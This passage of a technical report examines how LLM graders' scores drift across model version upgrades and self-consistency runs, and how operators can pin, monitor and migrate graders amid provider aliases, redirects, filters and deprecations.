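Mistral Small 3.2 failed in a different way. It gave 93% of the pool the same score, which left 86% of all pairs of proposals tied. A fault in the pipeline probably wasn't the cause, because the software could read every reply and the written reasons were specific to each proposal. When Zhang and Yang asked the model only to list flaws, its lists separated clean from flawed proposals better than its predecessor's did. The model failed at the last step, when it turned its assessment into a number.

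Changing the temperature did not help. Rewording the rubric without changing its meaning raised the new version's spread from 0.31 to 0.53 points, still below the old version's 0.94, and barely affected the old version. On 48 pieces of Python code, half of them with a planted bug, Mistral Small 3.2 graded normally, although it was 0.79 SD more lenient than its predecessor. The collapse therefore depended on a particular combination of model, prompt and task, and a test on code would not have revealed it.

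Two random selections of 30% would differ in about 70% of their members, so Mistral's 59% turnover is not far from chance. Zhang and Yang later estimated that the version change added about 12 percentage points of turnover for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral, beyond the variation within a version. Those estimates imply a total turnover of about 52% for Gemma and 34% for Mistral, not the 39% and 59% in the main results. When nearly every Mistral score is the same, the tie-breaking rule probably decides most of the selection. The old Mistral also changed 38% of its own selection on a second run. All three upgrades changed the selection by more than the variation within a version, but the exact percentages are rough.

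### Whether the versions differ only in what they know

A new version may have been trained on more papers than the old one, and might judge a proposal differently because it has better information. If so, giving both versions the same information should bring their scores closer together. Zhang and Yang tested this by adding about six facts per proposal to the prompt, extracted by a model from a third family. One fact, for example, was that the proposed method would be evaluated on four named datasets. As a control, they also tried placebo packets of general statements about the field, with no information about the proposal.

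| Gap between old and new version | Rubric only | With real facts | With placebo facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 80 proposals (new version more lenient) | 0.32 SD | 0.24 SD | 0.15 SD |
| Gemma, 48 proposals (new version stricter) | 0.26 SD | 0.23 SD | 0.15 SD |

The real facts narrowed the gap by an average of 0.06 SD, which is within the range of chance, and the data rule out an effect of 0.143 SD or more. The placebo packets narrowed it more than the real facts did. Any effect of the packets therefore came from the extra text in the prompt, and the facts themselves had no measurable effect.

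Zhang and Yang also gave the graders a list of the proposal's weaknesses, drawn from the human reviews. This shrank the gap for Qwen but hardly at all for Gemma, and a preregistered repeat on Mistral found no effect. When the list came from a different proposal, the old Qwen lowered its scores for clean proposals by 0.95 points and the new one by only 0.30. So the versions also differ in how much official-sounding but irrelevant criticism lowers a score. This matters for any pipeline that shows its grader reviews or notes along with the output.

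These tests are limited because the fact packets, which deliberately left out evaluation, matched only about 5% of the flaws that reviewers had confirmed, and the lists of weaknesses matched 29%. Evidence written by an expert might have a larger effect. Prior knowledge may also play a small part. The new Qwen could identify 29% of the papers behind the proposals, against 12% for the old one, and the gap between versions was 0.155 SD larger on the papers it recognised. Putting real facts in the prompt reduced this extra gap to 0.04 SD, but the recognised papers were also older and better, so the comparison is weak evidence.

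### Five version changes in essay grading

The essay-scoring audit *LLM Judges as Raters* covers more graders than Zhang and Yang do, including commercial ones. Its author, Veerendra Sunkavalli, used 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Correctors on public essay platforms had scored them on five competencies worth 200 points each, for a total of 1,000. Twelve graders from four providers scored every essay three times with the official rubric in Portuguese. Sunkavalli registered the hypotheses before collecting the data.

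The main measure was severity, or how low a grader scores on average compared with the human reference. The most lenient grader, Llama 3.3 70B, scored 30 points above the human average, and the most severe, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 189 points below it. Sunkavalli also tested the graders on a set of English essays that two trained people had each marked. The two people's averages differed by about 1% of the scale, while the graders' averages spread over 15% to 33% of it.

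The panel contained five pairs of successive models. In the table, a positive shift means the newer model was more lenient. Small mismatches between columns come from rounding.

| Version change | Average relative to humans, old to new | Shift | Correlation with human scores | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | −101 to −56 | +45 | 0.51 to 0.51 | 0.32 to 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −56 to −189 | −133 | 0.51 to 0.53 | 0.36 to 0.25 |
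| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −127 to −147 | −19 | 0.55 to 0.56 | 0.36 to 0.35 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | −148 to −23 | +125 | 0.47 to 0.50 | 0.18 to 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | +30 to −40 | −71 | 0.50 to 0.53 | 0.38 to 0.38 |

To test whether chance could explain the shifts, Sunkavalli repeatedly swapped the version labels at random and recorded the largest shift each time. All five real shifts were larger than 99% of these. Sampling noise is also unlikely to explain them, because setting the temperature to 0 changed each grader's average by at most nine points.

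Correlation doesn't detect these shifts because it measures only how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. Taking 133 points off every essay leaves the correlation unchanged, since each score stays the same distance from the average. The correlation stayed the same or rose slightly in all five pairs. Someone choosing between Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 on correlation alone would have slightly preferred 4.6, which scored the average essay lower by more than an eighth of the scale.

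The last column gives quadratic weighted kappa, which counts exact agreement on a category and penalises each disagreement by the square of its distance, so a grader that is consistently too harsh scores lower. Sunkavalli had predicted "silent drift", in which an update shifts severity while weighted kappa stays within 0.02 of its old value. Severity did shift in all five pairs, but kappa also changed by more than 0.02 in every pair, and in four of them the change was clearly different from zero.

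The Llama pair comes closest to silent drift. Its average score fell by 71 points while its kappa stayed at 0.38, probably because the old model scored about as far above the human average as the new one scored below it. The estimate was too imprecise to confirm that kappa had not changed. A change in kappa also doesn't show whether the grader became harsher or more lenient, but a change in the average score does. Sunkavalli found that rescoring a small fixed set of essays was enough to detect most of the shifts.

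The audit's main limit is that all the graders ran on one hosting platform, Amazon Bedrock, so each shift may include differences in how the platform served the two models. The open-weight results make it plausible that new weights alone could cause such shifts, but they don't show how much of the 133 points came from the weights. The human reference is also uncertain, since the essay platforms did not document who did the scoring. Using the graders' average as the reference instead leaves their order and spread unchanged.

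### Whether newer versions are more accurate

A change in verdicts would be easier to accept if the new grader were reliably better. Yang and colleagues tested this along two upgrade paths, one through four sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and the other through four successive releases from the Chinese company MiniMax, M2 to M2.7. The graders compared pairs of answers in three datasets and assigned one of three labels in a fourth. The researchers counted how often the graders matched the reference judgments.

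Only the step from Qwen3 1.7B to 4B reliably improved accuracy, and only on two of the four datasets. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky comparisons, accuracy rose from 46% to 62%. On two other datasets, the largest Qwen3 scored slightly below the smallest. No MiniMax release was significantly better or worse than the one before it, and none of the differences on the paired comparisons exceeded 2.2 percentage points. Similar accuracy does not make the MiniMax releases interchangeable as graders, because many answers can change while accuracy stays flat, as the medical-exam case showed.

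Yang and colleagues also reversed the order of the two answers and counted how often the verdict changed. The rate fell from 32% for the smallest Qwen3 to between 12% and 15% for the MiniMax models, including 14.7% for M2.7, the newest. Among their eight graders, the more accurate ones were less sensitive to order.

That pattern doesn't hold within every model family. *Reliability without Validity* measured position bias as how far a grader's rate of choosing the first answer was from 50% when it saw each pair in both orders. The bias rose from 0.2 percentage points in Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.8 in Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 0.8 in Claude Sonnet 4 to 1.5 in Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 5.3 in GPT-4.1 to 8.3 in GPT-5.4, although the smallest of these increases may be due to chance. All three newer models nevertheless agreed better with the objectively correct answers in the JudgeBench test.

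In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) tracked individual verdicts across successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama, keeping the prompts fixed. Each grader read a search query and a passage and rated the passage's relevance from 0 to 3. Human assessors had already rated the same passages. The researchers used two grading methods. In UMBRELA, one prompt sets out the relevance criteria and asks for a rating. In EXAM, a model first writes a list of questions that a good passage should answer, and the grader then rates how well the passage answers each one. The questions stayed the same for all versions in a family.

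Llama improved with each version and Gemini Flash Lite mostly did, while the other families improved with some versions and got worse with others. The effect of changing versions could depend on how the operator had written the criteria, most clearly in the move from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini. Exact agreement with the human ratings fell from 56% to 36% under the UMBRELA method on the first of two test collections, but rose from 39% to 45% under EXAM.

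Yu and colleagues then counted regressions, cases that the old version rated correctly and the new one rated wrongly. Under UMBRELA, the regression rate from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini was 28%. This must be a share of all the passages, although they describe it as over a quarter of the old model's correct ratings. Exact agreement fell by about 20 points from a level below 61%, and losing 28% of the correct ratings could not cause a drop that large. The new model therefore wrongly rated nearly half of the passages that the old one had rated correctly.

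Better versions also got some ratings wrong that their predecessors had got right. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite agreed with people more often than version 3.1 did, yet 5.7% of the ratings went from right to wrong. The smallest such share that Yu and colleagues highlight was 2.3%, between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash under UMBRELA. EXAM usually produced more of these regressions than UMBRELA after small updates. Between Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.5 Flash, the share was 4.8% under UMBRELA and 11.5% under EXAM, perhaps because an error on any one question can change EXAM's final rating.

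To find out why, the researchers had Gemini 3.8 Flash read the old and new versions' reasoning for each lost rating in the Gemini Flash family. Under EXAM, in 18% of the losses, the new version's reasoning was sound but the number it gave contradicted that reasoning, a milder form of what happened to Mistral Small 3.2. The categories are more trustworthy than the exact percentages, because the explanations came from a member of the family under study and people checked only 50 of them.

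### How often a grader disagrees with itself

*The Coin Flip Judge?* measured average flip rates of about 14% within a single version, but few of its 29 questions had rates near the average. For half of the questions, the flip rate was no more than 4% for GPT-4o-mini and 6% for GPT-4.1-mini. Eight questions had rates above 20% for each grader, and one reached 56% for GPT-4.1-mini.

Abel Yagubyan, the author, had each grader compare the same two answers 50 times and choose either answer or a tie. He defined the flip rate as the share of runs that departed from the most common verdict, so with three possible verdicts it can exceed 50%. Two single calls disagree more often than the flip rate suggests. A grader that splits 86 to 14 between the two answers has a flip rate of 14%, but two of its calls disagree about 24% of the time.

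These figures are probably near the upper end of what an operator would see, because Yagubyan chose pairs of answers that were almost equally good, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. The runs also shuffled the order of the answers, so some of the flips may come from a preference for one position. Repeating the comparison and taking the majority helps, but it took 11 runs for the majority to match the 50-run result 95% of the time, and for the hardest questions even 50 runs were not enough.

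Graders are much more consistent when they check one specific requirement at a time. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, used Claude Opus 4.5 to grade 30 answers about software five times, and all five verdicts agreed on 99.2% of 510 criteria. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) ran a similar test with GPT-5 and found that verdicts changed at least once in five runs for 2% of criteria written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 9% of those written by the smaller Qwen3-32B. Both studies attribute this consistency to criteria that stand alone and test one thing, which leave the grader less room for interpretation.

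Even if a grader's verdicts on single criteria rarely change between runs, its result for the whole output can change much more often. If an output must meet 20 criteria and each verdict has an independent 1% chance of flipping, at least one will flip about 18% of the time. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents write research papers, reports results from two graders that each marked the same 52 papers four times against detailed rubrics. GPT-6 Astra gave the same overall grade all four times to 86.5% of the papers, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 57.7%. An operator who switched from the first grader to the second would see overall grades change more often between reruns, even if the two graders agreed on average.

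A grader can rarely disagree with itself and still give wrong verdicts. *Reliability without Validity* found that two graders, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, almost always repeated their own verdicts but strongly favoured answers in one position. In a more extreme case, Mistral Small 3.2 changed only 3% of its top-scoring selection on a second run, because nearly all its scores were tied and the same rule broke the ties both times.

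### Whether newer graders are stricter

A newer grader isn't always harsher than the one it replaces, though Zhang and Yang describe this as a common planning assumption. Their results and the essay audit together cover nine changes from an older model to a newer one. Four newer models were stricter: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick. Four were more lenient: Qwen 3.6, Mistral Small 3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Nova 2 Lite. Gemma 4 was stricter on the test items and about the same on the wider pool. Nine cases on two kinds of text can't establish how often newer graders are stricter or more lenient.

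The belief that newer graders are stricter may come from the upgrades people remember. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 SD stricter than GPT-5.4 on Zhang and Yang's 48 test items and 0.73 SD stricter on 220 other proposals, where a third of the decisions at a passing score of 6 changed. Scores also fell with the upgrades to Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, but they rose from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5. A more capable model of the same generation isn't reliably stricter either, since DeepSeek's V4 Pro was 0.42 SD more lenient than its cheaper V4 Flash.

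Whether a new version is stricter or more lenient can also depend on the task. Qwen 3.6 was clearly more lenient than Qwen 3.5 on research proposals, but the two gave almost the same average score on code. Yu and colleagues studied relevance ratings and found that new versions of Gemini Flash made errors in both directions. Under EXAM, a third of the lost ratings came from scoring a marginally relevant passage as irrelevant, and 14% came from giving too much credit to a passage that mentioned the topic only in passing.

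Some of the impression of strictness may come from comparing graders with people. Eleven of the twelve essay graders scored below the human reference. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three language models and a classifier-like grader called Jev with human raters on seven sets of graded criteria. On six of the sets, all four graders gave lower average scores than the human raters. An operator who replaces human raters with a model should therefore expect lower scores, but this comparison is little help in predicting how scores will change when one model replaces another. Nova 2 Lite scored 125 points higher than its predecessor but still 23 points below the human reference.

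## Fixing the grader's version and planning for its withdrawal

The researchers in the upgrade studies above chose which versions to compare and could call both. An operator who wants similar control has to pin the grader by naming one exact version, so that later calls reach the same model. How well pinning works depends largely on who runs the model.

| Option | What stays fixed | What can still change | Cost |
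|---|---|---|---|
| Alias | The name in the configuration | The model, whenever the provider chooses | No upkeep, but verdicts that change without warning |
| Dated snapshot | The weights, until the shutdown date | Serving stack, filters, fallback models | A forced migration every year or two |
| Snapshot on a cloud platform | The weights, if automatic upgrades are off | The same, plus the platform's own dates and rules | The same migration, and more settings to check |
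| Open weights on the operator's machines | Weights, software and settings | Small numerical differences between runs | Hardware, staff and possibly a weaker grader |

### Aliases

An alias needs no maintenance because the provider upgrades the model behind it. According to Google's release notes, gemini-flash-latest moved to Gemini 3 Flash Preview on 21 January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May. A grader that used this alias therefore ran on at least three models between January and May.

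An alias can also point to another alias. On the same January day, Google pointed gemini-pro-latest at gemini-3-pro-preview. On 9 March it shut that model down and pointed the name gemini-3-pro-preview at Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. If gemini-pro-latest still pointed to the old name, its users were switched to a new model a second time, without anyone editing that alias.

A model name can be an alias even if it doesn't look like one. In November 2024, Google moved plain gemini-1.5-flash to version 002 along with gemini-1.5-flash-latest. The new version accepted a narrower range for top_k, which limits how many candidate words the model picks from, and Google reduced any value above 40 to 40. Operators who had set it higher had their model and their top_k setting changed at the same time.

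An alias is reasonable when nobody will compare today's verdicts with last month's, for instance while a team is still drafting its criteria, but it is a poor choice for a published score or a content rule that has to be applied consistently over time.

### Dated snapshots

A snapshot should keep the same weights until the provider withdraws it, but a date in the name doesn't guarantee this. Google released gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25 to paying customers on 4 April 2025. On 6 May it released a newer preview, 05-06, and redirected the March name to it. From 26 June both names pointed to the stable gemini-2.5-pro, so the March name had pointed to three models in under three months.

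The developer forum post *What is the status of Gemini Pro 03-25 (free) -> 05-06 remapping?* (2025) quotes Google's announcement of the first redirect, which said that "no action is required to use the improved model". The developer who posted it tested the change on 7 May, got a reply labelled with the free experimental version from March, and suspected that Google had applied the redirect and then suspended it. In another thread, *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a developer had asked for the March preview and found the May preview named in the reply. Both developers could check which model answered because Google's replies include its name, but a grading pipeline that stores only the verdict loses this information.

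That model was a preview, but a stable release can also be replaced quickly. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash as generally available on 13 August 2026. Eight weeks later, on 8 October, it deprecated the model and began routing all requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Operators whose graders used 3.7 Flash got this upgrade without choosing it. In the study by Yu and colleagues, the same upgrade turned some correct ratings wrong.

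Gemini 2.5 Pro, which several of the studies above used as a grader, was also withdrawn. On 18 September Google restricted the 2.5 models to existing users but said they were "not deprecated" and that it would keep serving them until further notice. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a feed that copies Google's announcements, shows that the withdrawal notice came 45 days later. Since 1 December, requests for gemini-2.5-pro have gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash, a model from Google's cheaper line. Google has also announced that requests for Gemini 4 Argon, which it released on 13 October, will go to Gemini 4 Carbon from 15 December.

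These redirects can also break the software around a grader. In the move from 2.5 Pro to 3.8 Flash, Google replaced the numeric limit on reasoning with a choice of levels. It also removed the temperature setting and the option to write the start of the model's reply, which some operators use to force a verdict into a fixed format. Google warns that Carbon can spend more tokens on reasoning than Argon, so under a tight length limit more replies could end before the verdict, as happened to Ayyagari with Gemini 2.5 Pro. A redirected request is billed at the new model's rates, so the cost can change too. Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026) reports that the price of Gemini 3.8 Flash will double on 1 January 2027.

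Anthropic's *Model deprecations* explains that requests for a retired model fail with an error instead of being redirected to another model. The error interrupts grading, but it is easier to deal with than a redirect because nobody can mistake it for a verdict.

Pinning a snapshot also doesn't keep the request format from changing. Anthropic's API version of 21 October 2026 rejects the temperature setting for every model, so an operator who wants to keep sending temperature 0 to an older Claude grader has to stay on an earlier API version. The newer models reject any non-default temperature under every API version, so setting temperature to 0 to reduce flips works only with the older graders.

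### Snapshots on a cloud platform

Many organisations reach the same models through a cloud company, which adds its own rules. Those of Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, are the most detailed. Microsoft retires a generally available model 18 months after launch, or sooner if the model's maker sets a shorter life. It emails customers at least 60 days beforehand and doesn't grant extensions. Microsoft says that the weights of these models are fixed and that its security patches don't affect outputs. That assurance doesn't cover unintended changes, such as those caused by Anthropic's three serving faults in 2025.

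What happens to a standard deployment depends on a setting that the operator can change at any time. Microsoft offers three:

| Upgrade setting | When Microsoft adopts a new default version | When the current version retires |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrade once a new default is available | Switches to the new version | Switches to the current default |
| Upgrade once the current version expires | Stays on the old version | Switches to the next available version |
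| Opt out of automatic upgrades | Stays on the old version | Stops working and returns errors |

Under the first setting, Azure could move a team from gpt-4o version 2024-08-06 to 2024-11-20 with two weeks' notice of the new default. The second setting keeps the version fixed only until a set date, which the operator may have forgotten, and then changes the grader. Opting out is the safest choice for a grader, provided someone is ready to deal with the errors. Deployments with reserved capacity, which Azure calls provisioned, never upgrade automatically. If the customer asks Azure to migrate one in place, traffic moves over 20 to 30 minutes, and a batch graded during that time could contain verdicts from both models.

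In March 2026, when two versions of gpt-4o retired on Azure's Standard tier, Microsoft automatically upgraded their deployments to gpt-5.1, a model from the next generation. That model had not previously been available anywhere as a Standard deployment, which processes data in one region, so customers could have tested it only through another type of deployment. Microsoft also upgrades region by region, so a team that runs one grader in two regions may temporarily have a different model in each.

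The same model can have different retirement dates on different platforms. Microsoft's schedule from mid-2026 set GPT-4.1's retirement for 14 October 2026. OpenAI will shut down the same snapshot in its own API on 14 January 2027, and Microsoft will keep it in Azure's separate cloud for the US government until 14 October 2027. Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed Claude service also set their own dates for Claude models. Anthropic advises customers of any cloud platform to check which dates apply to them and not to wait for an email.

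The suggested successors also differ. For gpt-4o, Microsoft suggested gpt-5.1 and OpenAI suggests GPT-6 Luna. Some of the models Microsoft suggested were themselves close to retirement. In the same schedule, gpt-4o-mini was to retire on 1 October 2026 in favour of gpt-4.1-mini, which was due to retire 13 days later. Microsoft suggested replacing o3-mini with o4-mini, which had about eleven weeks left when o3-mini retired.

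### Open weights

An operator who downloads an open-weight model can keep it indefinitely, even if the developer deletes its page. Sites such as Hugging Face, where most developers publish these models, keep a history of each model's files and give every revision a hash, a string computed from the contents. The model's plain name works like an alias because the developer can upload corrected files under it. An operator who loads the model by its revision hash gets the same files each time.

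Besides the weights, the files usually include the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, and a template that arranges the criterion and the output into the form the model was trained on. Correcting the template can change verdicts as easily as changing the weights. The serving setup should also be fixed, including the inference software and its version, the numerical precision, the type of chip, the batch size and the sampling settings. Lower precision saves memory but slightly alters the model's calculations, so a compressed copy is, strictly speaking, a different grader.

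Some variation remains even then, because the rounding and batching effects that Ayyagari suspected in hosted graders also occur on private hardware. But the operator can control the batches and measure the variation, knowing that the model has not changed.

The main costs are hardware and staff. Gemma 4's 31 billion parameters, at two bytes each, take up about 62 gigabytes of accelerator memory, more than most single consumer graphics cards have. The grader may also be weaker than the best hosted models.

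Renting an open-weight model from a platform is cheaper but gives up part of the benefit. Microsoft scheduled hosted copies of Llama 3.1 and several DeepSeek models for retirement in June and July 2026. Customers can still download the weights or move to another host, but the new host will have a different serving stack. Customers of a closed model can't do either. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models and hopes to make them available again at some point, but for now researchers can't use them for comparison.

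### Safeguards and filters around a pinned model

Pinning fixes which model a name refers to, but it doesn't prevent the refusals and fallbacks to other models described in the first section. The main example is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026.

An operator who has turned on retries for Fable 5 should also plan for the withdrawal of its fallback models. Anthropic promises to keep Fable 5 until at least 9 June 2027 and Opus 4.8, one of the fallbacks, until at least 28 May 2027. If it retired each on the earliest date, the operator would lose the fallback twelve days before the main grader. The fallback may also grade the harmful outputs it receives more strictly or more leniently than Fable 5 grades the rest under the same criterion.

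Without a fallback, the filter returns a refusal, and the pipeline needs a rule for how to count it. Suppose a grader passes 700 of 1,000 outputs. The provider then tightens a filter, and the grader refuses to grade 40 of them, 10 that it had passed and 30 that it had failed. Its verdicts on the other 960 stay the same.

| Treatment of refusals | Passes | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failed | 690 of 1,000 | 69.0% |
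| Leave out | 690 of 960 | 71.9% |
| Count as passed | 730 of 1,000 | 73.0% |

Changing the filter barely lowers the pass rate under the first rule and raises it under the others. The third rule is the most dangerous on a platform, because 30 outputs that the grader used to block now pass. Developers can easily adopt this rule by accident, for example by writing software that blocks a text only when the grader returns "fail".

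The safest treatment is to record a refusal as a third result and send the output to a person or a second grader. OpenAI's *Fine Tuning*, the reference for its grading interface, lists separate error fields for a grader's refusal, an unreadable reply and a server fault, so an operator can count each kind. A sudden rise in refusals suggests that the provider has changed a filter. An open-weight grader on the operator's own machines has no provider filter, but it may still refuse because of how its developer trained it.

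### How much notice operators get

OpenAI's schedule is the most useful one to study closely, because OpenAI publishes the date of each notice next to the shutdown date.

| Model | Type | Stated minimum notice | Notice and shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, o3 | Generally available | 6 months | 11 June to 11 December 2026 |
| GPT-5.1 | Generally available | 6 months | 1 October 2026 to 1 April 2027 |
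| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions | Generally available | 6 months | 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027 |
| gpt-image-2 | Image generation | 3 months | 10 November 2026 to 10 February 2027 |
| gpt-5.5-cyber-preview | Preview | As little as 2 weeks | 5 November 2026 to 1 February 2027 |

OpenAI gave three months' notice for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, half of what it had promised. Its policy allows shorter notice when safety or compliance requires it, but it has not invoked that exception here. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) pointed out the short notice soon after the announcement and found that OpenAI gave no reason. Microsoft's schedule retired GPT-4.1 on the day OpenAI gave notice, which may be a coincidence. The January date still stood in late November. Operators should therefore expect six months' notice but allow for only three.

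OpenAI's announcement lists dated snapshots, but much software calls the models by the plain names gpt-4o-mini or gpt-4.1-mini. According to Digital Matters, OpenAI's model pages mark these models as deprecated but do not show which snapshot each plain name points to. A team that used a plain name may therefore not know which version produced its old verdicts.

Other providers give less time. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice. It gave 61 days for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it retired on 30 November 2026, and 60 for Claude Opus 4.5, which it will retire on 22 January 2027. In an earlier version of *Model Deprecations*, it promised at least six months, subject to a footnote. Anthropic also publishes the earliest possible retirement date for each active model, usually a year after release. Claude Haiku 4.5, the steadiest of Ayyagari's graders, is still available, but its earliest date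 passed on 15 October 2026, so Anthropic could give 60 days' notice at any time.

Google's release notes show no consistent interval between announcement and shutdown. The interval was 103 days for the Gemini 2.0 models and 11 days for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The entry that announced Gemini 3.7 Flash's deprecation also announced that the redirect had begun.

### Fine-tuned graders, dedicated graders and the tools around them

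Some operators fine-tune a hosted model, training it further on their own labelled examples so that it applies their criteria more closely. OpenAI now withdraws a fine-tuned model together with its base model, though when it deprecated two GPT-3.5 snapshots in 2023, it exempted the models that customers had built on them. A grader fine-tuned from GPT-4.1 through OpenAI will stop working on 14 January 2027. On Azure, Microsoft will keep fine-tuned versions of the same model running until 14 October 2027.

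A fine-tuned grader is harder to replace than a standard model, because the operator has to train a new one, and OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning to new jobs. The labelled examples are more useful in the long run than the fine-tuned model, since the operator can use them to train or test any successor.

Dedicated graders can be withdrawn too. OpenAI's older moderation classifier was available under three names, text-moderation-007, text-moderation-stable and text-moderation-latest. All three stopped working on 27 October 2025, so operators who had chosen the numbered version or the "stable" name got no extra time. OpenAI recommended the newer omni-moderation as the replacement.

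A provider may also withdraw the tools in which a team keeps its grader. OpenAI announced on 3 June 2026 that it would close its Evals platform, where customers defined graders and ran them over test sets. It made existing evaluations read-only at the end of October and scheduled the shutdown for 30 November. It set the same shutdown date for reusable prompts, which customers stored on its servers and called by reference. OpenAI directs Evals customers to Promptfoo, another testing tool, and advises moving stored prompts into the application's own code.

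A team that kept its criteria, instructions and thresholds only on these services could lose more by missing the export than by changing models. Without the exact prompt, nobody can reproduce the old policy, even while the old model is still running. A grader moved to a new tool also needs checking, even if its model name is unchanged, because the new tool may fill in the prompt or read the reply differently.

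### Recommended replacements change

When OpenAI announced GPT-5's shutdown, it recommended a successor, and then revised the recommendation before the shutdown date arrived.

| Model shutting down on 11 December 2026 | Recommended in August 2026 | Recommended in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6.1 Sol |
| GPT-5 mini | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-6.1 Terra |
| GPT-5 nano | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-6 Luna |

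Two teams that used GPT-5 with the same criteria and followed OpenAI's advice could therefore now have different graders. The team that migrated earlier has had more time to test its new grader, but the other team's model is newer and will probably stay available longer. If they compare pass rates next year, part of any difference may come from when each team migrated.

OpenAI also revises entries for models it withdrew long ago. Its entry for the Codex models it shut down in March 2023 now recommends gpt-4o, whose first snapshot dates from May 2024. Anthropic does the same, recommending Claude Haiku 4.5 in place of models it retired in 2024. The current page is therefore not a reliable record of why a team chose a particular successor, so the team should save a dated copy when it chooses.

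The replacement a provider recommends can itself be close to withdrawal. In March 2026, OpenAI shut down an early GPT-4 snapshot, having recommended GPT-5 or GPT-4.1 as the replacement. A team that switched on the last day would have had under nine months on GPT-5, or under ten on GPT-4.1, before having to switch again.

### Benchmarks that lose their grader

Published benchmarks have the same problem, but many outside teams depend on one choice of grader. Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions in many subjects, has used o3-mini to decide whether a model's final answer matches the reference answer. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of conversations about health, uses GPT-4.1 to check replies against criteria that doctors wrote. Several studies in earlier sections also used graders that are about to be withdrawn.

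| Benchmark or study | Grader | Shutdown in the maker's own API |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | o3-mini | 23 October 2026 |
| *Agentic Rubrics* | GPT-5 | 11 December 2026 |
| HealthBench | GPT-4.1 | 14 January 2027 |
| *The Coin Flip Judge?* | GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini | 14 January 2027 |
| *SWE Atlas* | Claude Opus 4.5 | 22 January 2027 |

The October shutdown appears to have gone ahead on schedule. Batista (2026) reported in *Fim de uma era* that OpenAI had switched off older GPT-4 and o1 models from the same list that day.

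Changing the grader probably matters less for Humanity's Last Exam than for HealthBench. Deciding whether two short answers agree leaves little room for interpretation, although graders can still disagree over units or rounding. HealthBench requires a judgement on each of many criteria, some about tone or completeness, and a successor could be noticeably stricter there. OpenAI's recommended successor to GPT-4.1 is GPT-6 Luna, which reasons before answering by default. That recommendation is general advice to developers and doesn't establish that GPT-6 Luna grades medical answers as GPT-4.1 did.

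A maintainer who names a new official grader has to rescore every model's saved answers or list the old scores separately to avoid the problem that Pozzobon and colleagues found in HELM. Some OpenAI customers may be able to delay this choice by buying dedicated capacity, which keeps a model running after its shutdown date. They arrange this with OpenAI's sales team, and it doesn't help outside researchers who want to reproduce a score through the ordinary API.

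### A procedure for the operator

The steps below assume a hosted grader. They also apply to open weights when the operator plans to change hosts or hardware.

1. Record exactly what is running: the full model name, the platform and region, the API version, the prompt, the settings, the threshold and the rule for refusals. Next to these, write the shutdown date or, if none exists, the earliest date the provider allows. OpenAI's list of models has an optional shutdown_date field and Microsoft publishes similar dates through its own interface, so a script can check both every day. Include any fallback model, and look for plain names in plug-ins and saved settings as well as in code.

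2. Choose a successor before the provider announces a shutdown. With 60 days' notice, a team that takes a week to see the announcement and three weeks to choose and adapt a model has 32 days left to compare the two. When Google redirects a name on the day of the announcement, it has none. Prefer a successor with a late earliest date. On Anthropic's list, for example, Opus 4.8 could go in May 2027 but Opus 5.5 not before 22 September. Save the provider's current recommendation too, even if the team decides against it.

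3. Run both graders on the same outputs while both exist. A sample of daily traffic is enough to begin with, and the old grader's verdicts should keep deciding what passes until the comparison is complete. Grade part of the sample twice with each model to measure its noise. On Azure, use separate deployments with automatic upgrades off, so that the old grader can't change during the comparison.

4. Before the old grader stops, have it grade the outputs that are likely to matter later, such as the test set behind a published score, disputed cases and anything with a human label. Hartmann and colleagues did this for Perspective API at a much larger scale. No one will be able to obtain these verdicts after the shutdown.

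5. Keep the complete outputs with the verdicts. For each call, store the grader's raw reply, the model name requested, the model name returned, the time, and any refusal or error. The verdicts alone show what the old grader decided, but a later team can compare it with a new grader only if it still has the texts.

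## Testing whether the model behind an API has changed

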